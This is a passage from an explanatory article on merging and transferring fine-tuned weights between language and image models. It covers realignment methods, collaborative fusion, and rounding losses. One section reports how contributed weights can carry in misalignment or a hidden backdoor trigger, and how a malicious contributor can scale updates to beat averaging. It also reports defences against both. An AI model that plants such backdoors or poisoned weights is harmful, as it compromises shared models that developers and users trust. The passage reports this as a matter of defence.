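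The higher total indicates that the first unit of one model corresponds to the second unit of the other. The developer therefore reorders the difference from (0.2, −0.3) to (−0.3, 0.2) and adds it to (2.1, 1.1), which gives the intended result of (1.8, 1.3).

In a real network, the order chosen for one layer affects the match in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching method therefore improves the order of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. It takes seconds and needs no data, but it doesn't guarantee the best match.

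They tested it by averaging pairs of image classifiers that they had trained from different random starts. They measured the barrier, which is how much worse the worst model on the straight line between two networks performs than the two networks themselves. For wide networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, realignment removed the barrier entirely, but a barrier remained for narrow networks. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, realignment reduced the barrier by 67%.

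Combining many models makes this harder. *Git Re-Basin* includes a method that aligns each model with the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of models not yet aligned usually performs badly, so it is a poor target. It proposes merging models in pairs instead, so that eight become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation.

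Language models add a difficulty because their attention layers are divided into parallel heads, and moving single units from one head to another changes what the model computes. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, first pair up whole heads, using a measure that does not depend on the order of the units inside them, and then reorder the units within each pair. A developer needs to do this only once for each pair of model versions and can then move any number of fine-tunes between them.

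One experiment used two CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The researchers fine-tuned the first model on four image tasks and added the resulting weight changes to the second. The last two columns of the table give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Second model alone | Difference added as it was | Difference realigned first |
|---|---|---|---|
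| Satellite images | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |

Realignment turned every loss into a gain. It also protected the second model's other abilities. On an unrelated image test, the unaligned house-number difference lowered the model's score by 16.45 points, while the realigned one lowered it by 0.48.

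But these gains are small compared with those from the original fine-tuning. The first model reached well over 95% accuracy on house numbers after fine-tuning, while the second reached 49.6% with the realigned difference. When Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to set a separate scale for each layer, the second model's accuracy rose to 56.5%. An original developer that had retrained its model from scratch would lose nearly all of this derivative's improvement, so it would do better to ask for the fine-tuning data.

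### Fusing contributors' models again and again

*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of distant versions by having everyone start again from the same model in each round. Its procedure is the closest in this literature to the flywheel Zuckerberg described.

1. A central repository publishes the current model.
2. Each contributor downloads it and fine-tunes it on their own data, which they keep private.
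3. Each contributor uploads the resulting weights.
4. The repository averages all the uploads, publishes the average as the new current model, and the next round begins.

The experiment used 35 datasets and RoBERTa-base, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers picked eight datasets, each to represent a contributor. They judged the current model by how well it performed after being fine-tuned for a particular task. By this measure, it beat the original RoBERTa by up to 2.33 points on average. Averaging fine-tuned models only once gained 0.92 points, and training a single model on all the data gained 1.62.

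The final model was better than the original on 75% of the datasets, and its largest loss was 1.73 points. On tasks that were not used in the fusing, it beat the original by 6.73 points after 20 rounds, with only 100 labelled examples per task. This is good evidence that downstream fine-tunes contain something generally useful and that averaging them can capture it.

However, all the contributors were simulated. They took part on schedule, used the same training settings and always started from the latest model. On Hugging Face, people fine-tune whichever version they like and upload the result months later, if at all. The OLMo snapshots suggest that late contributions could seriously damage the shared model if it has changed a lot in the meantime. RoBERTa is also very small by current standards, and the experiment measured classification accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an average of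 fine-tuned chat models would still refuse harmful requests.

### What a contributor's weights can bring in

Averaging reduces each contributor's influence. If eight people fine-tune the same model and the repository averages the results, each person's difference from the original weights is reduced to one-eighth. A malicious contributor can cancel this by multiplying their difference by eight before uploading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention harmful uploads as an open problem and suggest regularly testing the shared model and looking for unusually large differences.

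Checking the size of the weight changes would catch the contributor who multiplied theirs by eight, but it would probably miss a fine-tune that had stopped refusing harmful requests after a few training steps, perhaps without its maker knowing.

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that several popular methods of merging language models passed on a contributing model's misalignment along with its expertise. To address this, they generated safety examples and used them, along with examples of each model's speciality, to decide how much of each model to include. SafeMERGE, a 2025 method by Djuhera and colleagues, blends in weights from a safety-trained model only in layers where a fine-tuned model has moved away from safe behaviour.

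These defences require examples of the behaviour to avoid. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, is designed to escape detection in such tests. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed with image models that a single backdoored contribution can compromise a merged model, and that an attacker can design the backdoor to keep working at different merging scales. An original developer that accepts weights from strangers therefore takes a risk that it would avoid by accepting a recipe, which its staff can read and carry out themselves.

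### Small updates that disappear in rounding

A good update may be lost when it is added to the released model, because computers store weights with limited precision. In bfloat16, the format that made Gemma's position numbers imprecise, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If an adapter adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1. The adapter would have to add more than 0.0039 to change the weight.

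In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) of Abacus.AI measured this loss in a derivative of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. The company wanted to correct small mistakes in long programming tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed, without disturbing the model's reasoning, so the adapter's changes were deliberately small. The typical change to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed by at least the half step needed to round to a new value.

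Merging the adapter into the bfloat16 model left 34% of the update's size. The surviving part pointed in a rather different direction from the update the adapter had learned, with a cosine of about 0.26 between them. In Nvidia's compressed version of the same model, which stores weights in a mix of formats including 8-bit and 4-bit, 7% survived. The merge changed none of the 4-bit weights that the adapter was supposed to change.

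A larger update would lose less to rounding, but Sandha and colleagues found that versions further from the original solved fewer tasks. So they rounded the weights at every training step exactly as they would be rounded for release, which let training correct for the loss. Just as little of the update survived, but it was now enough to improve the model. Their bfloat16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 60.7 for Nvidia's original. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data kept the same share of its update but lost most of its benefit. Sandha and colleagues were testing their own company's product, though the company has published the weights for others to check.

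Rounding can interfere with feedback at more than one stage. If Nvidia subtracted its own weights from the Abacus.AI model, it would recover only the rounded change, which consists of whole rounding steps in a small fraction of the weights. Adding that change to a similar model at full strength should work. Scaling it down to a third, as a developer might after testing several values of λ, would make each one-step change too small to survive a second rounding. Averaging eight models could also erase it, unless several contributors had moved the same weights in the same direction. A developer can avoid this by storing the result at higher precision, but the model then takes up more memory. Downstream developers can help by publishing the adapter as a separate file, before any rounding, and stating which format it was trained for.

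Safety repairs seem especially likely to be lost, because the people who make them usually try to change as little else in the model as possible. The refusals that returned in a quantised copy of R1 1776 may be an example.

### Whether leading developers merge outsiders' weights

No leading developer is publicly known to have merged an outsider's weights into one of its official models. Unfamiliarity with the technique is unlikely to be the reason, since Meta described averaging models from its own experiments in its 2024 technical report on Llama 3. Meta knew what data those models were trained on, had trained them from a common starting point, and needed no one's permission to use them.

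Weight transfer also offers the smallest savings to the companies best placed to use it, because the fine-tuning it replaces costs little compared with the pre-training they have just paid for. Lin and colleagues expect weight transfer to be most useful to groups that cannot afford to retrain for every new release, such as communities working on less common languages.

Downstream developers have fewer reservations about using each other's weights. *QEFT* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how an adapter trained for Llama 2 on science and logic questions was merged into StableBeluga, a fine-tune of Llama 2 by other developers. The combined model, Stable-Platypus2, did better than either of the models it came from.
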